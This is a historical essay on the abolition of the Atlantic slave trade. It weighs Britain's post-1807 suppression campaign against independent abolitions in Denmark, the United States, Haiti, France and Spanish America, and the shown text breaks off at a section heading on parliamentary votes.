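# The abolition of the slave trade and whether one dissenting power is enough to correct a moral wrong

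## The slave trade, Britain's reversal and the question it is used to answer

The Atlantic slave trade was the shipment of captive Africans to the Americas for sale, chiefly as plantation labour. European and American merchants ran it from the early sixteenth century until the 1860s. Britain, the largest carrier for most of the eighteenth century, outlawed its own part in 1807 and then spent sixty years pressing the other trading states to stop. Political scientists have since used the episode as evidence on whether one dissenting state can end a grave wrong everywhere when its rivals accept the practice, or whether that takes many states and movements, each acting on its own judgment.

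### The trade before 1807

A slave ship from Europe usually left port with trade goods, exchanged them for captives on the African coast, carried the captives across the Atlantic (the "middle passage") and came home with sugar. Ships from Brazil sailed straight to Africa and back. Many of the captives were prisoners of war. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the trade in Parliament, thought this did not excuse the trade. In *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade* (1807), he argued that demand for slaves often caused the wars and raids that supplied them.

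Ships took about 12.5 million people from Africa between 1501 and 1866, according to estimates in SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database of individual voyages hosted at Rice University. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried 5.8 million of them, British ships 3.3 million, French ships 1.4 million and Spanish ships 1.1 million. Dutch, American and Danish ships carried the rest. Eltis and Richardson (2022), in *Countries and regions in the Atlantic World where slave voyages were organized*, attribute almost three-quarters of all captives to vessels from seven ports, three of them in Brazil, three in Britain (Liverpool, London and Bristol) and one in France. Royal Museums Greenwich estimates that British and British colonial ships bought 3,415,500 people between 1662 and 1807 and that 2,964,800 survived the voyage, so roughly one in eight died on the way.

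The trade was at its height when the campaign against it began. Ships embarked about 2 million people in 1776–1800, some 80,000 a year, and the 1780s were the busiest decade. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, puts the British share at 52 percent of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, while the database puts it at only about 37 percent for 1776–1800. The estimates use different data, but much of the gap probably comes from the dates. The longer period includes the American war, which disrupted British shipping, and the years before the 1791 slave revolt in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) removed France's richest market. A rough check supports the higher figure for the later years. Royal Museums Greenwich counts nearly 400,000 Africans carried by ships from British ports in 1791–1800, and Kaufmann and Pape count 771,000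 landed in the main importing colonies and countries during the 1790s, so about half travelled on British voyages.

Britain was also the leading buyer of what the slaves produced. Its colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both that share and its share of the carrying trade were rising when it gave up the slave trade.

### Abolition, regulation and emancipation

In this history, "abolition" means government action to end the legal trade in enslaved people, as SlaveVoyages' *Glossary* defines it. Emancipation, the freeing of people already enslaved, came later almost everywhere. Spain ended the trade to Cuba in 1867, but slavery lasted there until 1886. In Brazil, slavery lasted until 1888.

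The British campaigners chose the narrower goal deliberately. Thomas Clarkson, a founder of their London committee, later explained that Parliament clearly had the right to regulate or abolish a branch of commerce, but that its right to interfere with property inside the colonies was doubtful. The committee also expected planters to treat their existing slaves better once they could no longer buy replacements. Wilberforce's further reason was what the trade did to Africa. He considered this the campaign's primary concern and complained that people kept mistaking the condition of West Indian slaves for its main object.

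Abolition also has to be distinguished from regulation, the milder reform available at the time. Parliament passed one such measure, a law limiting how many Africans a ship could carry. The sociologist Stamatov (2014) argues in *Beyond and against capitalism* that the movement was new because it refused to settle for such measures. Sympathy for suffering slaves was already common in sentimental literature, and it was compatible with the belief that the trade was too valuable to lose. The abolitionists held that no economic benefit could justify the trade and that it had to stop at once. The Whig politician Charles James Fox told the Commons in 1789 that regulating it would amount to "regulation of robbery and restriction of murder".

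The main dates, most of them from Kaufmann and Pape, are these.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1783 | Quakers send Parliament the first petition against the trade |
| 1787 | Campaigners found the London Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade |
| 1788 | Local committees send Parliament 102 petitions |
| 1791–92 | A second drive produces 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures |
| 1807 | After years of failed bills, Parliament bans the British trade from 1 May |
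| 1808 | The United States bans slave imports |
| 1815–26 | France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil agree in principle to end their trades |
| 1831 | France and Britain agree that each may search the other's merchant ships for slaves |
| 1833–38 | Parliament emancipates the slaves in the West Indian colonies, in two steps |
| 1839 | Parliament authorises the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent |
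| 1845 | Parliament does the same for Brazilian ships; Britain and France suspend their search agreement |
| 1848 | France emancipates its colonial slaves |
| 1850 | British warships burn slave ships in Brazilian harbours; Brazil begins to enforce its ban |
| 1862 | The United States agrees to mutual searches |
| 1867 | The trade to Cuba, the last large one, ends |

### The claim and its rival

The main support for the claim that one dissenting power was enough is Britain's role in suppressing the trade after 1807. Kaufmann and Pape call the British campaign the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They find that Britain bore almost all of the cost for sixty years and supplied nearly all of the warships, while other states resisted, evaded or agreed only on paper. They conclude that a single powerful state may sometimes undertake a costly moral action alone, for domestic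 political reasons, without an international agreement or shared moral view. This is a much weaker claim than that one power was enough. They present it cautiously, as a theory based on one case and not yet tested on others, and they credit separate French and American decisions with part of the decline in the trade.

The rival claim is that correcting a moral wrong needs many independent centres. A centre here is a state, movement or rebel force that can take a position on a moral question and act on it without anyone else's permission.

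The claim about independent centres differs from the theory that Kaufmann and Pape set out to refute. Several scholars of international relations had explained moral change by networks of activists who help one another across borders, spread principled ideas and put outside pressure on reluctant governments. Kaufmann and Pape find that such links did almost nothing for British abolition after its earliest years, and that links with French activists did harm, because during the French Revolution they let opponents portray the abolitionists as Jacobins. That is strong evidence against the network theory in this case, but it leaves the claim about independent centres largely unaffected, because centres can matter without cooperation or even goodwill between them. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848, during a revolution of its own and at a time when French opinion resented British pressure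 on the subject, so emancipation there was the act of an independent centre rather than a success for an Anglo-French network.

"One power" may also be the wrong description of even the British side. In Stamatov's account, the movement came first and forced the British state, and later international organisations, to accept the ban, while people in other countries organised against slavery in their own societies. A movement that can defy its government for two decades is a centre of power in its own right. Counting Britain as one dissenter in 1807 is therefore reasonable in discussing relations between states, but misleading as an account of how the dissent arose.

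### What "enough" can mean

One power might be enough to start a reform, to spread it to other powers, or to make it last, but evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

Going first is not enough for a state to start a general reform. Denmark ended its slave trade in 1802, five years before Britain, but Danish and other Baltic ships had carried less than 1 percent of all captives. Britain had half the trade at the time it withdrew and the strongest navy in the world, so its rivals had to take a position, even if they refused to follow.

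Spreading the reform is harder, because demand for slaves does not fall when one carrier leaves the market, and other ships can carry them instead. Opponents of abolition made this objection, and Wilberforce gave it a section of his *Letter*. The abolitionists hoped that other nations would soon follow Britain's example. Kaufmann and Pape judge that events quickly proved the sceptics right, and that British governments then had to bribe and coerce the states that had not followed.

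A reform can also spread and then collapse. Revolutionary France abolished slavery in the 1790s, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. To last, a reform has to outlive the government that made it and, where a foreign power imposed it, that power's ability to enforce it. The abolition of the Atlantic slave trade has lasted in this sense, since the trade did not return when British naval supremacy ended. This alone does not show whether British pressure made abolition durable or whether the former slave-trading states had by then acquired their own reasons to keep it.

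The two claims need not contradict each other, because one power could be enough to start a reform that only many centres can secure.

### One dissenter among several powers

Britain could dissent in 1807 because it was one power among several, and no higher authority could forbid the Act. France, Spain and Portugal could ignore the Act or profit from it, but none of them could strike it down. Yet the British case is sometimes taken to show what a single dominant power can do for morality.

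Britain had earlier stopped its own colonies from restricting the trade. In 1769 the Virginia assembly added a 15 percent duty on imported slaves, which raised the total to 25 percent, enough to stop the imports altogether. The Privy Council, the royal advisers who reviewed colonial laws, disallowed the measure in December 1770. According to Our American Revolution's *Privy Council Disallows Virginia Act to End Slave Trade*, the Council regarded the duty as a prohibition in disguise and held that Virginia could not pass laws that directly applied to people outside the colony, such as the merchants of Bristol and Liverpool. The Council had also disallowed South Carolina's outright ban on the trade, passed in 1760.

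South Carolina tried to restrict the slave trade almost entirely from fear of slave revolts, while in Virginia that fear was mixed with some moral repugnance. When Virginia's lower house petitioned the king in 1772, it called the trade one of great inhumanity, and Thomas Jefferson's draft of the Declaration of Independence listed the royal veto on laws restricting the trade among the king's offences. Virginia finally banned the import of slaves in 1778, two years after independence ended the king's power to veto its laws.

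For decades before 1807, Britain was the sole ruler of its empire and used that position to keep the slave trade open against subjects who wanted to close it. If a sole ruler changes its mind, the correction is quick. The Act of 1807 bound every British colony at once, despite the planters' plea that their own legislatures had to co-operate. But while a sole ruler is still in the wrong, no one else can end the trade first. The House of Commons voted down abolition in 1791. If it had been legislating for the whole Atlantic, Denmark could not have acted in 1802.

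A world of independent states made Britain's dissent of 1807 possible, but it also delayed the effect of that dissent for two generations, and captives suffered as a result. Other states had the same sovereign right to continue the slave trade as Britain had to abolish it. Kaufmann and Pape point out that the Royal Navy was strong enough to crush the trade, but that the law of the sea guaranteed merchant ships free passage in peacetime. A slave trader could escape by changing flags unless Britain had a search treaty with every maritime nation, which it never obtained.

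### Five stages of a moral correction

Calling abolition a moral correction means that it brought a lasting end to a grave wrong, even among people who did not want to give it up. This assumes that abolition was right, which nobody in this debate disputes. Even at the time, Prime Minister William Pitt called the trade the greatest practical evil ever to afflict the human race, although some of its defenders still argued that Africans were an inferior race. But the assumption affects what one may infer, because a state convinced of a mistaken cause could use the same money, treaties and warships to spread it. Kaufmann and Pape themselves warn that future crusades of this kind may be unwelcome.

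The British case can be divided into five stages, and the number of independent centres at work need not be the same in each.

1. Dissent: people come to regard an accepted practice as wrong and organise against it. The issue is whether this happened in one country or in several, and whether the enslaved themselves were among the dissenters.
2. Adoption: a state takes up the dissenters' cause. In Britain the committed abolitionists were always a minority in Parliament, so they needed allies with other motives.
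3. Cost: the state goes on paying after the first enthusiasm has passed. Kaufmann and Pape put the British bill at about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years, most of it in lost trade and dearer sugar.
4. Spread: other states stop too. Some may do so under pressure and some by their own decision, and the case for a single power depends heavily on the proportions.
5. Durability: the practice does not come back once the pressure is gone.

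## Opposition to the slave trade outside Britain

When Parliament banned the British slave trade in March 1807, the Danish trade had been illegal for four years, the United States Congress had just voted to end slave imports, and the slaves of France's richest colony had freed themselves by force. The historian Brown nevertheless argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that no country abolished slavery independently of the British Empire's example or force. Brown doubts that Portugal, France or the Netherlands would have had movements against their own slave trades without British pressure. This view fits the years after 1815, when Britain had defeated Napoleon and could pressure other countries, far better than it fits the thirty years before.

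### Quakers, Benezet and Wesley

Organised opposition to the slave trade began in North America. The earliest advocates were Quakers, members of a Protestant sect that rejected war and had no fixed creed. They started with their own members, many of whom owned slaves. Brown traces the sect's change of mind to its tolerance of dissent. Quakers had more freedom to disagree than members of most churches, where a hierarchy controlled what could be preached, so purists who thought slaveholding un-Quaker could keep saying so and eventually prevail. At first they wanted only to keep the sect faithful to its own principles. They tried to persuade outsiders later, in the political atmosphere of the American Revolution.

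Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, did the most to carry the argument to Britain. Brown considers him the only opponent of slavery for whom no other purpose mattered as much. Kaufmann and Pape note that his pamphlet *A Caution and Warning to Great Britain* (1767) reached few people, but his writings did reach John Wesley, the founder of Methodism. Faithroot's *Wesley and the Slave Trade (2) Wesley’s argument against Slavery* (2021) quotes a journal entry in which Wesley describes reading a book by "an honest Quaker" on "that execrable sum of all villainies". Wesley's 1774 tract, *Thoughts upon slavery*, took so much from Benezet that a reader wrote "pirated from Anthy Benezet" on the title page of one surviving copy.

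The evidence Wesley borrowed from Benezet answered the standard defence of the trade, that Africans were better off as slaves in the Americas. According to Gøbel's history of the Danish ban, *Danmarks slavehandelsforbud 1792* (2009), Erik Pontoppidan, the bishop of Copenhagen, still used this defence in 1760. Pontoppidan argued that Africans lived so badly at home that slavery made their condition no worse, and that it gave them the chance to become Christians. Wesley answered such claims by citing many authorities who testified that West Africa was fertile and its nations well organised and cultured. He also argued that slavery belonged to barbarous times, had died out as Christianity spread in Europe, and had returned only because the American colonies needed large amounts of cheap labour. A Philadelphia printer reissued Wesley's tract in 1784, which brought Benezet's evidence back to America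 under the name of a famous English preacher.

Kaufmann and Pape accept this debt and add that two Americans were behind the Quaker petition of 1783, but they see almost no useful foreign help for the British movement after that. Morgan (2010) disagrees, arguing in *Ending the Slave Trade* that abolition was "hardly a parochial British affair" because Danes, Americans, Haitians and Britons all knew what the others were doing and responded to it.

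The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kaufmann and Pape ask whether foreign activists persuaded or helped British ones, while Morgan asks whether events abroad changed what British politicians considered safe, profitable or urgent. The American Revolution is an example of the second kind of influence. During the quarrel, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters. Brown points out that neither side could have used this charge unless both already sensed that slavery was blameworthy. Before the quarrel, everyone in the empire except the slaves had gained from keeping quiet about slavery. Brown thinks that without the Revolution it would not have become a political issue in the same way. This effect did not require American abolitionists to win over members of Parliament. Foreign events may therefore have had a large effect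 in Britain after 1783 and foreign persuasion only a small one.

### Black writers, fugitives and rebels

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), also starts his account of abolition with the Quakers, because he finds it surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it, whereas slaves have resisted throughout history and their motives need no special explanation. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that this leaves out Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the Haitian Revolution, and the role of revolution, war and payments to slave owners in ending slavery. MacAskill's choice makes sense for explaining why attitudes changed among the beneficiaries, but Schliesser's objection is sound when counting independent centres of opposition, since resistance that is easy to explain may still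 have done much to end slavery.

Some of that resistance took place in Britain, where about ten thousand Black people lived. Morgan credits two fugitives, James Somerset and Joseph Knight, with effectively ending slaveholding in Britain through their court cases in the 1770s. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave whose autobiography later became a bestseller, told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown 133 Africans overboard so that the owners could claim the insurance. At the trial in 1783, the Lord Chief Justice treated the case as legally no different from the loss of horses. In 1787 Ottobah Cugoano, an African who had been a slave in the Caribbean, was probably the first to recommend that the Royal Navy patrol the Atlantic and intercept slave ships. Britain did not keep a regular squadron off West Africa for this purpose until some thirty years later.

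These men worked through British courts, readers and allies, so they belong to the British movement as much as to any foreign one. But they brought it knowledge that its white members lacked and seldom sought. Brown remarks that none of the leading abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves.

Captives also revolted on about one slaving voyage in ten, according to Morgan, and traders spent heavily on precautions and avoided the parts of the African coast where revolts were most common. Paul Isert, a surgeon who became Denmark's best-known critic of the trade, was sailing from the Gold Coast on the *Christiansborg* with 452 captives when they rose and took much of the ship. The crew killed 34 of them or drove them to their deaths before regaining control, and Isert was badly wounded and nearly died. His 1788 book described the horrors of the crossing and proposed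 growing sugar in Africa instead.

Resistance on its own did not produce abolition, however. Dutch colonists probably faced more of it than any others. Their colonies had the largest communities of escaped slaves in the Americas relative to population, and a revolt in Berbice in 1763 was perhaps the most successful in the Caribbean before 1791. Yet no abolitionist movement took hold in the Netherlands, and Morgan suspects that the revolts may even have been part of the reason. The timing in the British colonies does not fit either, because slaves there staged no revolts in the 1780s, when the British movement formed.

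### Denmark

On 16 March 1792, King Christian VII signed an edict to end the Danish slave trade, which gave traders until the end of 1802 to finish their business. Denmark was the first European slave-trading state to decide on abolition and the first to carry it out, but its ministers acted with Britain constantly in mind.

Ernst Schimmelmann, the finance minister, whose family owned four West Indian plantations with more than a thousand slaves, initiated the Danish ban. In April 1791 the House of Commons had rejected a bill against the trade. According to Gøbel's reconstruction of his reasoning, Schimmelmann expected the question to return soon, and expected Britain to ban the trade and then press every other slave-trading nation to do the same. He also knew that the Danish trade struggled to make a profit because of the cost of the African forts, and he had humanitarian convictions. By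 August he had a royal commission, with his private secretary as its secretary. Its report, signed in December, began with the political situation in England and ended with the hope that a Danish ban would make a great impression on other slave-trading nations.

Morgan calls the Danish decision a pre-emptive strike by a small power that wanted to avoid a clash at sea. *Imperial Reform and the 1792 Abolition of the Danish Slave Trade* (Einarsson 2026) gives more weight to domestic policy. In the same years, Danish governments dismantled old trading monopolies in Iceland and northern Norway and reformed agriculture at home, and Einarsson sees the ban as part of this turn towards free trade and free labour. The edict gives little basis for choosing between these explanations. In the English translation that Southey prints in *1792*, the preamble refers vaguely to "the circumstances attending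 the slave trade" and then to the usefulness of having the islands cultivated by labourers born there. Gøbel finds no ethical or humane grounds in it.

Public opinion in Denmark played a small part. The Danish National Archives' *Timeline on the Danish slave trade* records articles against the trade but no great debate, and attributes most of the criticism to the influence of the English debate. Denmark may also have influenced Britain. Gøbel thinks news of the edict caused the Commons to take up the question again on 2 April 1792. But the British petition drive of that winter would have been reason enough for a debate, so the Danish news probably added an argument more than it prompted one.

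The ten years of grace did great harm. The government opened the trade to ships of all nations, lent planters money to buy Africans, and let importers export extra sugar for each person they brought in, with a preference for women. It wanted to build up a population that could maintain itself by births. Danish ships carried about 2,500 people a year in 1793–1802, so roughly a quarter of everyone they ever took across the Atlantic made the voyage after the king had signed the ban. The slave population of the islands rose from 28,000 in 1791 to 36,000 in 1803, although deaths still exceeded births. Research on St. Croix by Rasmus Christensen, Justin Roberts and Philip Morgan, summarised in In the Same Sea's *New Publication* (2024), found that planters used the new arrivals to extend cultivation and imposed harsher work, and that mortality rose both immediately and in the longer term. When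 the period ended, many planters still believed that they could not maintain the enslaved population without imports, according to the Danish National Archives' *Sources on slavery in the Danish West Indies*.

The government refused their appeals and the ban took effect on time, but its reach was limited. Foreign slavers went on using St. Thomas as a free port, landing about 2,000 captives a year there on the way to other colonies, until British forces occupied the islands in December 1807 and stopped all imports and exports of slaves. On the Gold Coast, Danish officials took part in the trade until the 1820s. Emancipation came much later and for other reasons. In 1847 the Danish state decided to phase out slavery over twelve years. Many slaves feared they would not live to see the end of it. The National Museum of Denmark's *The Abolition of Slavery in 1848* relates that several hundred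 gathered in July 1848 and threatened to burn the town. The governor-general then freed all the slaves.

Denmark's decision thus supports Brown's claim in an odd way. Danish ministers acted because they expected Britain to ban the trade, but the British ban came fifteen years later than they had forecast. Had they known how long Parliament would take, they might well have waited.

### The American bans

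The American colonies had begun restricting slave imports before the Revolution, and Britain had overruled some of their laws. Morgan attributes these restrictions less to moral feeling than to a wish to control who settled in the colonies and to the growth of their slave populations by births, which meant most planters could do without the trade. He thinks the moral case would have had far less influence without these conditions. After independence, every state passed some law restricting or prohibiting imports. The Constitution drafted in 1787 gave Congress power over foreign commerce but allowed slave imports to continue until 1808.

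Several northern states went further and began to end slavery itself, though slowly. Under gradual emancipation, as the historian Beauvois describes it, the children of slaves had to work for their mothers' owners for a number of years, which compensated the owners in labour. These laws complicate Brown's claim, because they came decades before Parliament freed any colonial slaves. Brown himself thinks Massachusetts could well have outlawed slaveholding on its own even without the Revolution.

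The states could also reverse their decisions. In December 1803 South Carolina reopened its slave trade, hoping to supply the lands that the United States had just bought from France in the Louisiana Purchase. This angered the rest of the country and strengthened the case for a federal law. Congress passed one on 2 March 1807, three weeks before the British vote, and it took effect on the first day the Constitution permitted. The law passed without a great campaign and met little opposition. Many southern planters favoured a ban, and politicians paid more attention to the schemes of the former vice-president Aaron Burr than to the law.

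Kaufmann and Pape say that the United States then took almost no steps until 1862 to stop slavers from using its flag. Marques (2013), in *The United States and the Transatlantic Slave Trade to the Americas, 1776-1867*, gives more detail. Before the ban, merchants in Rhode Island ran complete slaving businesses. James D'Wolf, the best known of them, financed at least 43 voyages between 1791 and 1808, owned plantations in Cuba and later sat in the Senate. This American branch of the trade collapsed fairly quickly after 1808, and Americans turned to serving foreign slave traders instead. They sold ships to Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders, captained voyages for them, and supplied the American flag and papers that kept British patrols away.

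From 1820 Congress treated slave trading as piracy, punishable by death, but the penalty was carried out only once. One captain convicted under this statute received two years in prison and a fine of 200 dollars, and President Buchanan pardoned him in 1857. American officers caught Nathaniel Gordon, the one man executed, off Africa in 1860 with 897 people below deck. By the time his case came to judgment, the Republicans had won the presidency and the Civil War had begun. He was hanged in February 1862, the year of the American search treaty with Britain.

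The American ban was therefore independent of Britain and largely effective at home, where slavery could grow without imports. Abroad, however, slave traders used the American flag as one of their main ways to evade British suppression. An independent power that corrects its own conduct does not necessarily help to correct that of others, and its sovereignty may protect those who continue the trade.

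### Saint-Domingue and Haiti

In the 1780s the French colony of Saint-Domingue produced about half of the sugar and coffee consumed in Europe and the Americas. Its slaves revolted in August 1791. Ferrer (2012) writes in *Haiti, Free Soil, and Antislavery in the Revolutionary Atlantic* that within a month the rebels numbered in the tens of thousands and had destroyed more than a thousand plantations. Colonial officials began to decree emancipation in August 1793, and in February 1794 the National Convention in Paris extended it to all French colonies. In Ferrer's view, the Convention was in a sense ratifying what the rebels had already achieved in much of Saint-Domingue.

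This centre owed nothing to British pressure, and its revolutionaries had to defeat a British army as well as a French one. Britain, at war with France from 1793, invaded the colony, held about a third of it by the spring of 1794 and seemed likely to take the rest. Its troops withdrew in 1798 after enormous losses. Late in 1801 Napoleon sent an expedition to subdue the revolutionaries and re-establish slavery. It captured Louverture but could not conquer the island, and most of the French force surrendered in November 1803, as Pierrot recounts. On 1 January 1804 the victors declared the independence of Haiti, the only state founded by former slaves.

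In Haiti, enslaved people forced abolition on those who profited from slavery, and it proved permanent. The freedom they won was incomplete, however. After 1807 the country was divided between two rulers, neither of whom would consider restoring slavery. Henri Christophe's government in the north kept large estates that "attached" workers had to cultivate, while Alexandre Pétion's republic in the south broke up many of the estates and distributed the land.

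It is less clear how much the Haitian Revolution helped slaves elsewhere. The historian Robin Blackburn, in Workers' Liberty's *Robin Blackburn on the dynamics of anti-slavery* (2017), calls it a much bigger blow to slavery than the British Act of 1807, because it destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas. But the loss of one slave economy, like the withdrawal of one carrier, made the trade more profitable for the rest. Sugar prices rose, and planters from Cuba to Brazil, hoping to take over the lost market, demanded more enslaved Africans. Morgan calls the destruction of Saint-Domingue an immense boost to plantation slavery, and Cuba went on to become the world's largest sugar producer.

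Haiti had abolished slavery, but its governments promised not to interfere with slavery in neighbouring colonies, because a small state without diplomatic recognition needed to make that promise to survive. They still acted against slavery within that limit. The southern constitution of 1816 recognised as Haitian every person of African or Indian descent who came to live in the republic. In January 1817 seven enslaved sailors from Jamaica took their master's schooner, the *Deep Nine*, and sailed to Haiti. The owner followed them and asked Pétion to return his property. Pétion replied that the men had become Haitians on landing and that no Haitian could be a slave. Ten years after the Act of 1807, a British admiral took up the owner's case, without success.

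Haiti also used its courts against the slave trade. In 1816 the mostly American crew of a Cuban slaver, the *Firefly*, mutinied off Cape Verde on the way to Africa and brought the ship to Port-au-Prince. *Illegal Under the Laws of All Nations* (Walker 2019) examines the admiralty court's file on the case. The prosecutor denounced the slave trade as contrary to the law of nations, and the judges condemned the ship on a narrow reading of a seventeenth-century French maritime law. Spain still allowed the trade to Cuba at the time. Nobody knows how many such cases Haitian courts heard, because this is the only complete file known. Haiti never had a navy that could reduce the traffic much, but it was taking legal action against foreign slavers before Spain agreed to let Britain do so.

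### Haiti's effect on Britain

Morgan divides the effect of the Saint-Domingue revolt on the British campaign into three phases. At first the revolt helped, because abolitionists could say that it proved the slaves' humanity and that it resulted directly from the huge numbers of Africans whom planters had recently imported. These arguments had some influence in the Commons, which voted for gradual abolition in April 1792, but the House of Lords did not agree.

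Opinion in Britain then turned against the abolitionists, who lost about ten years. After reports of massacres and ruin, many people came to believe that freedom for slaves meant chaos, and once war with France broke out, reformers risked looking like friends of the enemy. British victories in the Caribbean also revived hopes of a larger sugar empire. When French armies that included freed slaves threatened the British islands in 1795, the government sent the largest expedition that had ever left the country. It also bought so many Africans as soldiers that it became the slave traders' biggest single customer.

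After 1804 Haiti again helped the abolitionist cause. France had lost its main colony and much of its ability to take over the trade if Britain left it, so abolition looked less risky. It also looked more necessary, because slaves had shown they could revolt successfully. *The Times* of London, which had been hostile to Haiti and to abolition, changed sides. The Black regiments that had defended the British islands gave abolitionists evidence of courage and loyalty, and the government freed all ten thousand of these soldiers in 1807.

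Seymour Drescher, a historian of British abolition, is sceptical of such claims. He argues, according to Sheller's review of his debate with Blackburn and David Brion Davis, that some changes credited to Haiti, such as American import restrictions, were under way before the revolt, and that others, such as French emancipation, did not last. He also doubts that so small a country was driving British policy. Petley, by contrast, points to newer research on how the ideas and actions of slaves, particularly during the Haitian Revolution, shaped the debate in Britain. In *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution*, published in History Today, Blackburn complains that historians too often present abolitionism as white, Anglo-Saxon and Protestant.

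The dates support Drescher's view that Haiti cannot explain why Britain had an abolitionist movement, since British petitioners had already organised on a large scale in 1788, three years before the revolt. Haiti is a much better explanation of why Parliament refused to act in the mid-1790s and found it easier to act in 1806–07. In *The fires of liberty*, Swanson (2024) finds that the revolution exposed disagreements that had existed among American abolitionists from the start of their movement. Congress banned trade with Haiti in 1806.

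### France: emancipation, reversal and emancipation again

The French decree of 1794 went further than anything Britain did before the 1830s. It ended slavery outright, and in effect the French slave trade with it, as History Workshop notes. It also had a military use, since freed slaves could fight for France against Britain. The decree never applied in Martinique, because Britain, which later led the campaign against the slave trade, occupied the island that year and kept slavery in place.

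In 1802 Napoleon reopened the slave trade and restored slavery in Guadeloupe and French Guiana, where the Republic had declared enslaved people free in 1794. By 1804, according to Ferrer, both slavery and the trade were thriving again in Guadeloupe and Martinique. The people re-enslaved in Guadeloupe who survived were not freed again until 1848.

The same law had covered both Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue, and the same ruler tried to revoke it in both. Freed people in Guadeloupe resisted and lost, but those in Saint-Domingue won, and emancipation there outlasted the government that had proclaimed it. A central government had adopted the decree within a few years of the first revolt, and a central government with different interests could drop it just as fast. The outcome depended on whether another centre of power, in this case an army of former slaves, could refuse to go along.

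The French reversal unintentionally made it easier for Britain to abolish the slave trade. While emancipation was French policy, British conservatives could dismiss abolition as a dangerous French experiment. After Napoleon restored slavery, Kaufmann and Pape observe, abolition became a way for Britain to show its moral superiority over France.

France's second and final emancipation of its slaves came with the revolution of February 1848. Unlike the first, it remained in force after the republic that enacted it fell. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society had sent French abolitionists money and organisational help, but French anger over British searches of merchant ships forced them to keep their distance. In the mid-1840s they resorted to arguing that France should free its slaves before Britain could stir them to revolt in a future war.

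### The Spanish American republics

From Haiti, Pétion gave substantial help to the expeditions of Simón Bolívar, who led northern South America's wars of independence from Spain in the 1810s and 1820s. In return, he asked Bolívar to free the slaves in the territories he liberated. Walker notes that historians have cited this support as one verifiable Haitian contribution to abolition abroad.

Most of the new republics ended slavery slowly. Many freed only children born after a certain date, who then owed years of labour to their mothers' owners, and some governments also paid the owners. Several did not finish ending slavery until the 1850s. But Chile ended it in 1823 and Mexico in 1829, before Parliament passed its emancipation act in 1833, so they cannot have been copying that act. The republics' decisions had little effect on the volume of the Atlantic trade, because the main Spanish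 American market for captives was Cuba, which remained a Spanish colony.

### The centres compared

In the table, a centre counts as independent of Britain if its decision was not mainly due to British pressure or the expectation of a British ban. By the 1840s every government knew of the British example.

| Centre | Date | What it ended | Independent of Britain? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
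| American states | From the 1770s | Slave imports; in the North, gradually, slavery | Yes; the early import laws partly defied British rule | Mostly; South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803 |
| Rebels of Saint-Domingue, later Haiti | 1791–1804 | Slavery and the slave trade | Yes; they fought British troops | Yes |
| Denmark | Edict 1792, in force 1803 | The Danish Atlantic trade | Only partly; ministers expected a British ban | Yes in law; trading lingered on the Gold Coast |
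| France, first emancipation | 1794 | Colonial slavery and, in effect, the slave trade | Yes | No; Napoleon reversed it in 1802 |
| United States | Act of 1807, in force 1808 | Slave imports | Yes | Yes for imports; Americans served the foreign trade until the 1860s |
| Spanish American republics | 1810s–1850s | Slavery, mostly by stages | Largely | Yes |
| France, second emancipation | 1848 | Colonial slavery | Largely | Yes |
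| Slaves of the Danish West Indies | 1848 | Slavery | Largely; a revolt forced the decision | Yes |

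## How a religious minority moved the British state and held it to the policy

Most of the centres in this table changed course through a revolt, a revolution or a decision by a few ministers, but Britain did so through a public campaign that lasted decades. The campaigners came mainly from a religious minority and never had more than a small group of committed supporters in Parliament, yet they got one government after another to act against a profitable trade.

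By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery immoral, according to Kaufmann and Pape, but almost nobody tried to stop it. Those who did were mostly Protestant Dissenters, with help from the evangelical wing of the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups, the Methodists, Congregationalists and Baptists, made up about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807. Their members were mostly artisans and middle-class townspeople, who had some money and education but little access to political power.

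### From a committee to a mass petition

*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), a history written for campaigners against animal farming, describes how the movement grew. After the petition of 1783, six Quakers spent three years sending pamphlets to politicians, clergy, bankers and magistrates, who mostly praised their compassion and did nothing. The Quakers needed a spokesman whom Parliament would take more seriously, and found one in Thomas Clarkson, an Anglican divinity student. Clarkson had entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted only to win, but the research persuaded him that someone had to end the trade. He then approached Wilberforce, who agreed to raise the matter in the Commons. Dissenters continued to supply nearly all the money and organisation, while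 Anglicans led in public because many Dissenting sects avoided politics and conservative Anglicans alarmed the defenders of privilege less.

Manchester turned the London committee's work into a national campaign. About one in five people there signed a petition, although the town sold large amounts of cloth to slave ships. Manchester's organisers then wrote to the chief magistrate of every major town and advertised the petition in newspapers. The 102 petitions of 1788 probably carried more than 60,000 signatures and outnumbered the petitions on all other subjects that year. Most came from the "inhabitants" of a place, whereas earlier petitioners had usually been people of rank. The *Gentleman's Magazine*, which had not mentioned slavery in 1787, mentioned it 68 times in 1788.

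Parliament held hearings, which gave the campaigners two years of sworn evidence to publish. After the Commons rejected abolition in 1791, Clarkson shortened the evidence into a book and toured the country with it. Women, who could not sign the petitions, started a boycott of West Indian sugar. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people took part, and sales may have fallen by a third or more. That winter's petition drive collected about 390,000 signatures, from just under a fifth of adult men. More people signed than could vote. Only four petitions supported the trade.

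### Fifteen years of votes

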